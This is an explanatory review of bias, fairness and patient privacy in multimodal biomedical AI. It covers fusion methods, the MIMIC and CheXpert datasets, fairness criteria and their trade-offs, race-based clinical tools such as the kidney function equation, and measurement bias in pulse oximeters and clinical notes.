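# Bias, fairness and patient privacy in multimodal biomedical AI

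## Multimodal clinical models, patient groups and the measures used to compare them

Multimodal biomedical AI is software that combines two or more kinds of patient data to diagnose disease or predict an outcome. For example, a 62-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Staff take a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a report on it, and the laboratory measures a dozen substances in her blood. A registration clerk records that she has Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A multimodal model takes the X-ray, report, blood results and insurance status as input and returns a probability that she has heart failure, say 59%. Doctors may use that probability to decide how soon to see her.

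A multimodal clinical model can be accurate overall and still miss disease more often in women, Black patients or people on Medicaid. To look for these gaps, researchers need patient details such as sex, race and insurance type, which privacy protection tends to remove or make less precise. This is why bias and privacy often come up together in medical AI.

Clinical models combine data types because each one leaves something out. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) lists images, clinical text, laboratory values and other structured records, signals such as heart tracings, and genomic data, and argues that each captures a different side of an illness. Tariq, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology*, describe a model at their own institution that checks head scans for bleeding. Several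 times a day, it alerts radiologists to patients in whom some blood is expected because they have just had surgery, which is context that the scan alone does not contain.

### How a model combines data types

Fusion is the step that brings the data types together. It can happen at the start, in the middle or at the end.

In early fusion, developers merge the inputs and then train one model on them. For the woman above, the merged input could be a single spreadsheet row with her blood values, her insurance code, the number of times the report mentions fluid, and the width of her heart on the X-ray. An X-ray has millions of pixels, so developers usually reduce it to a short list of numbers, called features, before merging.

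In intermediate fusion, which Tariq and colleagues call joint fusion, a separate neural network extracts features from each data type, and further layers combine these features. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error in the final prediction, so the image network can learn to extract the features of the woman's X-ray that are most useful alongside her blood values.

The distinction between early and intermediate fusion is a little unclear, because early fusion can also use features from a neural network. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call fusion intermediate if training updates the feature extractors and early if the extractors stay frozen. Of the 86 intensive-care studies they reviewed, 54 used intermediate fusion, 14 early, 9 late and 7 a mixture.

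Late fusion trains a separate model on each data type and combines only their predictions. Suppose the X-ray model gives the woman a 70% probability of heart failure, the report model 60%, and the model for blood values and insurance 30%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.06, or 59%. Late fusion is simple to build, but as Tariq and colleagues point out, it cannot learn how one data type complements another. For example, a slightly enlarged heart may mean more when a blood marker of heart strain is high, but a weighted average cannot account for this.

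The choice of fusion method also affects how a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic by which researchers compare groups, such as race, sex, age, insurance or income, can influence a prediction. With late fusion, the woman's insurance code can directly change only the score of the model that receives it, whereas with early or intermediate fusion it can change how much a finding on her X-ray counts.

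### Training on pairs of images and reports

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports. Many use contrastive training, in which one network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers and a second network turns each report into a list of the same length. Three X-rays and their three reports can be paired in nine ways, three of which are correct. Training adjusts both networks to make the lists more alike for the three correct pairs and less alike for the other six. After training on many thousands of pairs, the networks produce similar lists for an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs and for sentences that describe such fluid.

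This approach is attractive because nobody has to label the images by disease. To test for heart failure, for example, a user writes one sentence stating that the patient has it and another stating that the patient does not, and the software selects the sentence that is closer to the patient's X-ray. Developers call this zero-shot prediction because the model was given no labelled examples of the task.

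### The public datasets

Studies in this field often use the same few public datasets, and much of what researchers know about bias in chest X-ray models comes from them.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Contents | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2008–2022 | 364,627 patients | Laboratory values, vital signs, medication, billing codes; notes in a linked file | Yes |
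| MIMIC-CXR | Same hospital, 2011–2016 | 377,110 X-rays, 65,379 patients | X-rays and reports | Yes, through the link to MIMIC-IV |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 X-rays, 65,240 patients | X-rays and 14 labels; reports in CheXpert Plus | Yes, in CheXpert Plus |
| NIH ChestX-ray | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 X-rays, 30,805 patients | X-rays and disease labels | No |
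| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | Over 160,000 X-rays, about 67,000 patients | X-rays, Spanish report excerpts, 174 kinds of finding | No |

None of these datasets is a sample of the general population. MIMIC-IV covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. The NIH Clinical Center (2017) describes itself as a research-only hospital whose patients volunteer for clinical trials, and many of the patients in its X-ray collection had advanced lung disease. Linking datasets narrows the population further. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *MIMIC-IV* that joining the hospital records to the X-rays keeps only the patients who appear in both, and the X-ray set starts from emergency visits between 2011 and 2016.

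MIMIC and CheXpert also differ in racial make-up. Black patients account for about 16% of the X-rays in MIMIC and 5% in CheXpert, according to counts in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Asian patients account for 3% in MIMIC and 10% in CheXpert, and patients listed as "other" for 20% and 28%.

Most of the disease labels come from software that reads the radiologist's report. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses rules that search the report's summary for 12 kinds of abnormality and mark each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. An X-ray gets the label "No Finding" when no abnormality is marked positive or uncertain. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the NIH collection, likewise marked a report as normal if text mining found no disease in it.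 Physicians labeled 27% of the reports in *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) by hand, and a neural network labeled the rest. So a "healthy" patient in these datasets is usually someone whose report described no abnormality.

### What privacy protection does to the records

All four hospitals de-identified their records before release, which means they removed names, dates and other identifiers. One way to de-identify records under US health privacy law is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with substitutes, but other information could still link the data to a person. Anonymity is the stronger claim that nobody could reasonably link a record to the person it describes, even by matching it against other data.

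The Boston datasets show the difference between pseudonymised and anonymous data. For *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) gave each patient a random eight-digit number and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. They replaced names in the reports with three underscores and covered identifying text in the images with black boxes. The hospital records use the same patient numbers and date shifts, so a researcher can still tell that an X-ray dates from the second day of a patient's stay and look up the blood values from that morning. Multimodal research depends on this link, but it is also why "pseudonymised" describes the data better than "anonymous". People in the field use these words loosely. The NIH Clinical Center called its X-rays "anonymized" because it had removed all personally identifiable information, but this de-identifies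 the images without proving that they are anonymous.

### What the group labels mean

Race in a hospital database is a social category, ideally reported by the patient at registration, and a poor guide to biology. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, note that race and ethnicity are partly social constructs with unclear boundaries, and that people's answers may vary with their age, their socioeconomic position and how long they have lived in a society. Tariq and colleagues add that care settings record race differently and that some places forbid recording it. Entries can also differ within one hospital. According to MIMIC's online documentation, staff record race, insurance and language at each admission, and the entries may change from stay to stay, so an analyst who wants one race per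 patient has to choose which entry to use. The table that holds these entries has no row for the 141,175 patients whom the hospital saw only in its emergency department.

The entry for sex is also administrative. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, label the column "administrative gender". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write "sex" to match the underlying data, and note that hospitals do not routinely collect gender presentation, which plays a large part in how society treats people.

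Researchers divide patients into age groups at different cutoffs. The youngest group covers ages 0 to 20 in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study and 0 to 18 in Yang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues count no MIMIC X-rays in that group, so the 0-to-20 group in the same collection probably consists of patients aged 18 to 20, not children.

Clinical records almost never include income, so researchers use insurance type instead. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call it an "imperfect proxy". Patients on Medicaid often have low incomes, but Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so comparing Medicare patients with any other group largely means comparing people of different ages. The "other" category can be an even worse proxy. In version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, it covered 53% of hospital admissions and combined people with private insurance and people who had to pay for themselves.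 Version 3.0 separated them.

Patient data can also date from a different time than the images. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added reports, race, ethnicity and insurance to the Stanford X-rays, but the insurance entry is the patient's status in February 2024. Someone who was 50 and privately insured when X-rayed in 2005 could well be listed under Medicare.

A postcode is the other common stand-in. It reflects the average household in an area, which may be very different from the patient's own. De-identification also usually removes postcodes and other location details from public data.

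Researchers also combine two or more attributes to define intersectional subgroups, such as Black women. Every weakness in the separate labels carries over into the combination.

### Measuring performance

The usual measures all come from counts of patients. In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of heart failure for 100 people, and doctors later find that 40 of them have it.

| Predicted risk | With heart failure | Without heart failure | Observed share with heart failure |
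| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 5% | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| All patients | 40 | 60 | 40% |

To act on these risks, the hospital needs a threshold. For example, it might treat any risk of 50% or more as a positive result. The true positive rate is the share of ill patients who get a positive result, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who get one, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model wrongly labels healthy, here the other 16 of 40, or 40%.

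Lowering the threshold to 30% raises the true positive rate to 90% and the false positive rate to 40%, and reduces underdiagnosis to 10%. Yang and colleagues choose their threshold by maximising Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In this example J is 0.50 at both thresholds, although the higher threshold misses four times as many ill patients. A reported underdiagnosis rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

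AUROC does not use a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. Each of the 24 ill patients at 80% ranks above 54 healthy patients and ties with 6, for 57 points. Each of the 12 at 40% gets 45 points, and each of the 4 at 5% gets 18.

(24 × 57 + 12 × 45 + 4 × 18) / 2,400 = 0.825

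A model that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one 1.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. The model above is well calibrated in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it predicts a 5% risk but 10% of the patients are ill, so it understates the risk by half.

Many chest X-ray studies have the model predict "no finding", which often causes confusion because a positive result then means that the patient looks healthy. False positives are ill patients whom the model labels healthy, so the underdiagnosis rate is the *false positive* rate. If the 100 patients above had no other disease, the same 16 of 40 would count as false positives for "no finding" and as false negatives for "heart failure". The two counts can differ when there are several diseases. If a model misses a patient's heart failure but reports pneumonia, the result is a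 false negative for "heart failure" but not a false positive for "no finding", and the patient is still referred to a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concentrate on "no finding" because a patient who is wrongly cleared may get no care at all.

Researchers compare groups by filling in a table like this one for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. The subgroup performance gap is the difference between groups on a stated measure, and its size can depend heavily on the measure chosen. For example, the model might give a second group of 100 patients with the same illnesses half the risks it gave the first, so 40%, 20% and 2.5%. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.825 and the gap in AUROC is zero. But at the 50% threshold, nobody in the second group gets a positive result, so the model misses all 40 ill patients, compared with 16 in the first group. It would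 therefore fail a requirement such as equalised odds, which asks for equal true and false positive rates across groups.

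## When a difference in accuracy between groups counts as unfair

Equalised odds is one of several criteria for a fair model. Each is meant to prevent a different harm to patients, and a model usually cannot meet all of them at once. Whether a difference in accuracy between groups counts as unfair therefore depends partly on how doctors use the prediction.

### Four criteria

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines several popular fairness criteria, including the four below. Here, to "flag" a patient means to give them a positive result.

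| Criterion | Requirement | Harm it tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of each group | One group gets less of a service, such as follow-up visits |
| Equalised odds | The model flags the same share of ill patients in each group, and the same share of healthy patients | Missed disease and needless tests fall more on one group |
| Equal calibration (sufficiency) | Patients with the same predicted risk are equally likely to be ill, whatever their group | Doctors overtreat one group and undertreat another because the same number means different things |
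| Worst-group performance | The model does as well as possible for the group it serves worst | One group gets predictions too poor to rely on |

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group, regardless of who is ill. This is useful if the recorded diagnoses are unreliable, but a heart failure model that flagged equal shares of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds would be useless. Equal calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group, which can be true even if the model is poorly calibrated, for example if it predicts half of everyone's true risk. Comparing models by worst-group performance allows gaps between groups. By that measure, a model that finds 95% of cases in one group and 85% in another is better than a model that finds 80% in both.

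The choice of fairness criterion can depend on the clinical task. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit for clinical risk models, bases the choice on which error does the most harm. For readmission within 30 days, it prioritizes equal miss rates, since a patient the model misses may go home without extra support. For death in intensive care, where doctors may see an updated risk every hour, it prioritizes calibration within each group.

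Researchers who skip this step may be unable to tell whether a fix worked. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) compares ways of making MIMIC-IV death predictions fairer and finds that accuracy, sensitivity and false positive rate can lead to different conclusions about the same method. Without a clinically meaningful threshold, or a stated weight for each kind of error, its results cannot be used to rank the methods.

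### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a model has a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. It meets equalised odds exactly, but the disease is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
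| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 160/240 = 0.67 | 80/170 = 0.47 |

The last row gives the positive predictive value. If every flagged patient has a biopsy, a third of the biopsies in group A are on healthy people, compared with more than half in group B. To raise group B's value to 0.67 without missing more disease, the model would have to cut its false positives there from 90 to 40, a rate of 4.4%, which would make the two groups' false positive rates unequal. The model also fails demographic parity, because it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B.

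A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for risk scores in general, after a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics had shown that the software's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and its defenders had correctly replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants.

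The proof needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group who are ill, x the average predicted risk of its ill members and y that of its healthy members. In a calibrated model, the average predicted risk of the whole group equals p:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 0.25 for group A, where 20% of patients are ill, and 0.11 for group B, where 10% are. If ill patients average a 60% risk in both groups, healthy patients have to average 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B. So a calibrated model cannot give both groups the same average score for ill patients and the same average score for healthy patients, unless the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence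 is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to risks that a doctor estimates by hand.

### Does unequal performance show unfairness?

Many audits treat a performance gap as evidence of unfairness. The argument behind this can be set out in four steps:

1. Patients with the same illness have an equal claim to have it found.
2. A model that performs worse for one group meets that claim less well.
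3. With good enough data and methods, a model would perform equally well for every group.
4. So a gap means that someone has failed these patients in a way they could have avoided, which is unfair.

Few people would dispute that patients in every group have an equal claim to good care. A model's worse performance for one group may not mean worse care for that group, since this depends on how performance is measured. But the main weakness in the argument that a difference in accuracy is unfair is its assumption that a good enough model would have no such difference.

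Pfohl and colleagues tested this assumption by studying the best possible predictor for a given set of inputs. Its prediction for each patient is the true share of people with the same inputs who are ill, so more training data could not improve it. They found that this model generally performs unequally across groups that differ in how common an illness is, which signs precede it or how it appears.

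For example, suppose a model predicts the risk of heart failure only from whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Fluid is more common in older patients than in younger ones, but in both groups, 60% of patients with fluid and 10% of patients without it have heart failure. The best possible model predicts exactly these risks.

| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
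| Fluid, predicted risk 60% | 500, of whom 300 ill | 100, of whom 60 ill |
| No fluid, predicted risk 10% | 500, of whom 50 ill | 900, of whom 90 ill |
| Ill patients missed at a 50% threshold | 50 of 350 (14%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Patients classified correctly | 75% | 87% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it misses 60% of ill younger patients and 14% of ill older ones. An auditor who looked at overall accuracy would conclude that the model favours younger patients.

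Pfohl and colleagues worked through several such situations and confirmed the results in simulations. The best predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them. It guarantees equal true and false positive rates in only one, where the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and only if the model does not use group membership. But the best predictor that uses group membership is equally calibrated across groups in every situation, provided the data represent the patients the model is for.

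A gap alone therefore does not show whether a model is defective. Real models are not the best possible, and a gap may well come from too little training data on one group. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison that can link a gap to particular differences between the groups, though it cannot always rule out a poorly trained model. Their result also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that accurate prediction serves patients in every group, and they warn against taking either assumption for granted.

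A good reply is that the differences between groups may come from unjust care. Pfohl and colleagues themselves trace some of the health differences between racial groups to social conditions. The "best possible" predictor is also only the best for the inputs it has. In the example, it misses 90 younger patients because their X-rays show nothing, and a blood test might have found many of them. If a hospital orders that test less often for people on Medicaid, the best model for its records will miss more disease in those patients, which would be unfair. Measuring devices can have the same effect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites finger-clip sensors that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which delayed their treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

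The reply shows that an optimal model can still be part of an unfair system, but it doesn't show that a gap in accuracy means the model is faulty. This distinction affects the remedy. If the gap exists because some patients never get a test, the remedy is to order the test, since adjusting the model until its error rates match would leave those patients untested.

### Levelling down

Adjusting a model to close a gap can also harm patients directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. In an example with invented numbers, the model finds 80 of every 100 cases in Black patients and 90 of every 100 in white patients. Its developers lower the threshold for Black patients, so the model finds four more of their cases but also raises some false alarms. Lowering the threshold further would cause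 more false alarms than the clinic can accept, so a gap of six remains. The developers could still close it by raising the threshold for white patients until the model finds only 84 of their cases too. The model would then miss six more cases in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

Levelling down, which makes groups equal by worsening results for the better-served group, is easy to do by accident because the usual criteria require only that two numbers be equal, not that they reach any particular level. Developers typically choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the predictions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy least. Some of these predictions are for patients in the better-served group, so the software moves those patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Raising the worse-served group to the higher level would require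 changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced the effect with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using the toolkits' own example code with small changes. On census and credit data, the methods raised rates for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the advantaged one. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image models reduced the average true positive rate of *every* group, a result that would count as a success if researchers reported only the gap between groups.

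Their alternative is to set a minimum, for example that the model must find at least 85% of cases in every group. This also reduces accuracy, usually by causing more false alarms, but the model finds more disease. They object only to losses that help nobody. When a service is scarce, giving more of it to one group may require giving less to another, and that has to be justified on other grounds.

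### Race as an input to clinical tools

Pfohl and colleagues' result bears on a long-running dispute about whether clinical tools should use race at all. When patients with the same recorded data differ in risk by group, a model predicts more accurately if it includes group membership as an input. But including race means treating two patients with identical test results differently because of their race.

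The best-known case is the formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) recounts its history. A widely used equation from 1999 raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, on the claim that Black people have more muscle on average, and later versions raised it by 16% or 8%. In the US, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The 21% adjustment turned a Black patient's estimate of 18 into 22, so the patient had to get sicker before the wait began.

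The case for removing race starts from such harms. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, argues that racial categories match genetic ancestry poorly and that using them in medicine may reinforce disproven ideas about biology. Including race can also produce implausible results. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes heart risk equations that put a 40-year-old Black man who does not smoke at higher risk than a white man of the same age who does.

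The argument for keeping race in clinical algorithms is that it can correct for worse data about some groups. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults, mostly recruited at community health centres in the southeastern US. A family history of colorectal cancer normally signals a higher risk. Black participants reported one less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had slightly more cancer. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer within ten years among white participants, but did not predict cancer among Black participants.

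A model without race counts "no family history" as equal evidence of low risk for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half without race in the model and 74.4% with it. If a clinic screened that half, leaving out race would mean screening fewer Black patients. Adding race hardly changed AUROC for Black participants, from 0.608 to 0.611, so an audit of AUROC alone would have missed most of the effect. Zink and colleagues caution that a race adjustment can also do harm, for instance if the outcome the model predicts is biased.

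Including race in a model sometimes makes it fairer by some criteria but not by others. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients in Southern California. They fitted the model with and without race and ethnicity and counted a predicted risk of 5% or more as positive.

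| Measure | Without race | With race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration slope for Black patients (ideal: 1) | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| Widest gap between groups in missed recurrences | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Widest gap in false positive rate | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Widest gap in AUROC | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| AUROC for Black patients | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit for Black patients | 72.5% | 70.9% |

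Net benefit weighs the recurrences found against the false alarms, as a share of the most that any model could achieve. Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The case for this is good for calibration but weaker for AUROC. The AUROC gap narrowed mainly because the score fell for Black patients, who had the highest score to begin with, and no group's score rose. This looks like a mild case of levelling down. Only about 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the fall in their miss rate from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to roughly one person.

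A middle position is to replace race with the factors it stands in for. The Digital Medicine Society favours using the most relevant clinical and social factors over simply deleting race. The kidney equations give this some support, since the version with the 8% adjustment also used a second substance in the blood, cystatin C. But substitutes are not always enough. Zink and colleagues' results held after they added education, income and insurance to their analysis.

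### What happened when tools dropped race

In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists and patients recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that omits race, and the national transplant network required it from July 2022. From January 2023, transplant centres also had to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and apply to have their lost waiting time restored.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results in 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reported that 21,119 candidates had regained time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The policy's start coincided with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. Because donor kidneys are scarce, a gain for one group could easily have meant a loss for another, but the total number of transplants was growing. According to The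 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 7,484 of the candidates with restored time received a kidney during the study, and transplant rates remained highest for white patients.

These figures are good evidence that giving back lost time helped, but weaker evidence about whether the new equation is more accurate, because the study measured compensation for past delays. Khor and colleagues cite research in which an equation without race underestimated kidney function more in Black people than in white people. An underestimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it could also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. Accuracy matters more now that the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations want doctors to use estimates without race for medication decisions too.

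At the Chicago transplant centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients regained waiting time. Another 104 missed out because the centre could not find the old laboratory results that would have proved their case. Patients whose care had been scattered across clinics may well have been the least likely to have those results on file.

Outside kidney medicine, change has been slower. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But in 2025 the trade magazine For The Record described a study that found 48 such calculators, only seven of which had a version without race. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that even the race-free kidney equation has spread unevenly across health systems.

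Removing race from a kidney equation is at least simple, because the equation has only a few inputs. A multimodal model may have millions, and some of them can indirectly reveal race. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the other inputs identify a patient's group almost perfectly, the best predictor gives nearly the same predictions with or without the group label. Removing race from the inputs of such a model could therefore change its predictions very little.

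## How data collection, measurement and labelling disadvantage some patients

Many gaps between patient groups begin in a model's training data, and deleting race from the model's inputs does not correct those data. Before a model can learn from a patient, the patient has to reach a clinic, a clinician has to order a test, a device has to take a reading and someone has to write up the visit. A developer then picks one entry in the record as the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Any of these steps can go worse for women, people on low incomes or Black patients.

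### Who reaches care and who gets tested

Patients with insurance can still have unequal access to care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large US academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had more chronic illnesses than the white patients (1.9 against 1.2) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 against 4.9) and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

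Obermeyer and colleagues offer two broad explanations. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic because of distance, transport, work or childcare. Race can also affect care directly, for example through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white clinician. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the clinician was Black.

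When doctors test one group of patients less than another, more of that group's disease can go unrecorded. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women at a clinic have heart failure. Doctors order a heart ultrasound for 80 of the ill men but only 50 of the ill women, perhaps because they mistake some women's breathlessness for anxiety. The records then show heart failure in 8% of men and 5% of women. A model that fits these records perfectly will understate women's risk by half and men's by a fifth. Testing the model on other patients from the same clinic would not reveal the problem, because doctors would have missed cases among them at similar rates. Some patients also lack an entire type of data, such as scans, which is a further problem for multimodal models.

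Developers narrow the data further when they require complete records. For a model of childhood obesity, *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (Campbell, Bose and Masino, 2024) started with 49,694 matched pairs of children in the Philadelphia area. The study required a body mass index from two visits and recent insurance information, and only 4,777 pairs met all the requirements. Children who see a doctor irregularly may well have been the most likely to be excluded.

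Even so, the model had a higher AUROC for children enrolled in Medicaid or a related state programme, the study's measure of socioeconomic position, than for other children. The AUROC was also higher for Black children. Campbell and colleagues suggest this is probably because the diagnoses that best predicted obesity were more common in these groups. The result is a counterexample to the idea that disadvantage in care always produces a worse model. But by design, half the children in the study had obesity, so it cannot show whether the predicted risks would be accurate for poorer children in an ordinary clinic.

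The data can also include too few people from a group for a model to learn that group's patterns well. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* notes that training data come more often from lighter-skinned patients, which may make diagnostic models worse for people with darker skin. The same problem can affect women or men. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Larrazabal and colleagues in which a sex imbalance in medical images produced biased classifiers.

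### How well the instrument works

Pulse oximeters, the sensors that clip onto a finger, estimate blood oxygen from how much light the finger absorbs. They can read too high in people with darker skin because melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs some of the light.

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues measured how often pulse oximeters miss a dangerous lack of oxygen. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes, first at the University of Michigan Hospital and then in intensive care units at 178 hospitals. They counted how often the blood sample showed a true oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter gave a seemingly reassuring reading of 92 to 96%.

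| Hidden low oxygen | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, criticises Sjoding and colleagues for pooling oximeters from different makers. Pooling does make it hard to tell which devices are at fault, but it doesn't explain why Black patients fared worse overall. Recorded race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, so the figures don't show how the error changes from lighter to darker skin.

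Other researchers have since found the gap outside adult intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports it on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for white children. The evidence that this harms patients is weaker. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion, although patients with hidden low oxygen had worse outcomes fairly consistently than those without it.

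A model that takes oximeter readings as input can inherit the error. If it treats a reading of 94% as equally safe for everyone, it will tend to understate the risk for Black patients. The error can also affect the labels used to train a model, as it can in sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Many sleep clinics count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of two large US cohorts, about 20% fewer of Black participants' disturbances met this test. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable difference, which suggests that the oxygen test was undercounting. A model trained on the oxygen-based scores would learn to reproduce the undercount.

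Testing standards for oximeters have been slow to change. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers test the devices on at least ten people, including two with dark skin. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft, asks for much more. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that it recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The FDA also wants testers to judge skin tone by eye against a chart and to measure it objectively. Newer devices may be better. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives a typical error of 1.6% across diverse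 skin tones, but a single overall figure can't show whether the error is larger for some skin tones.

### What clinicians write

Clinical notes contain doctors' judgements as well as the facts of the illness. If doctors tend to write "non-compliant" about patients who could not afford their medicine, a model trained on their notes may learn to treat poverty as a refusal of care.

In *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024) compared the language in 12,905 notes about 1,562 patients. The notes came from 281 doctors in a network of clinics in the southern US between 2006 and 2014. Software scored each note for words on ready-made lists, such as negative adjectives. Notes about Black patients contained more negative adjectives than notes about white patients (a coefficient of 0.07) and more "fear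 and disgust" words (0.007). Notes about Hispanic patients contained fewer positive adjectives (−0.02), trust verbs (−0.009) and joy words (−0.03). These coefficients are on the software's own scale, so it is hard to tell how noticeable the differences would be to a reader.

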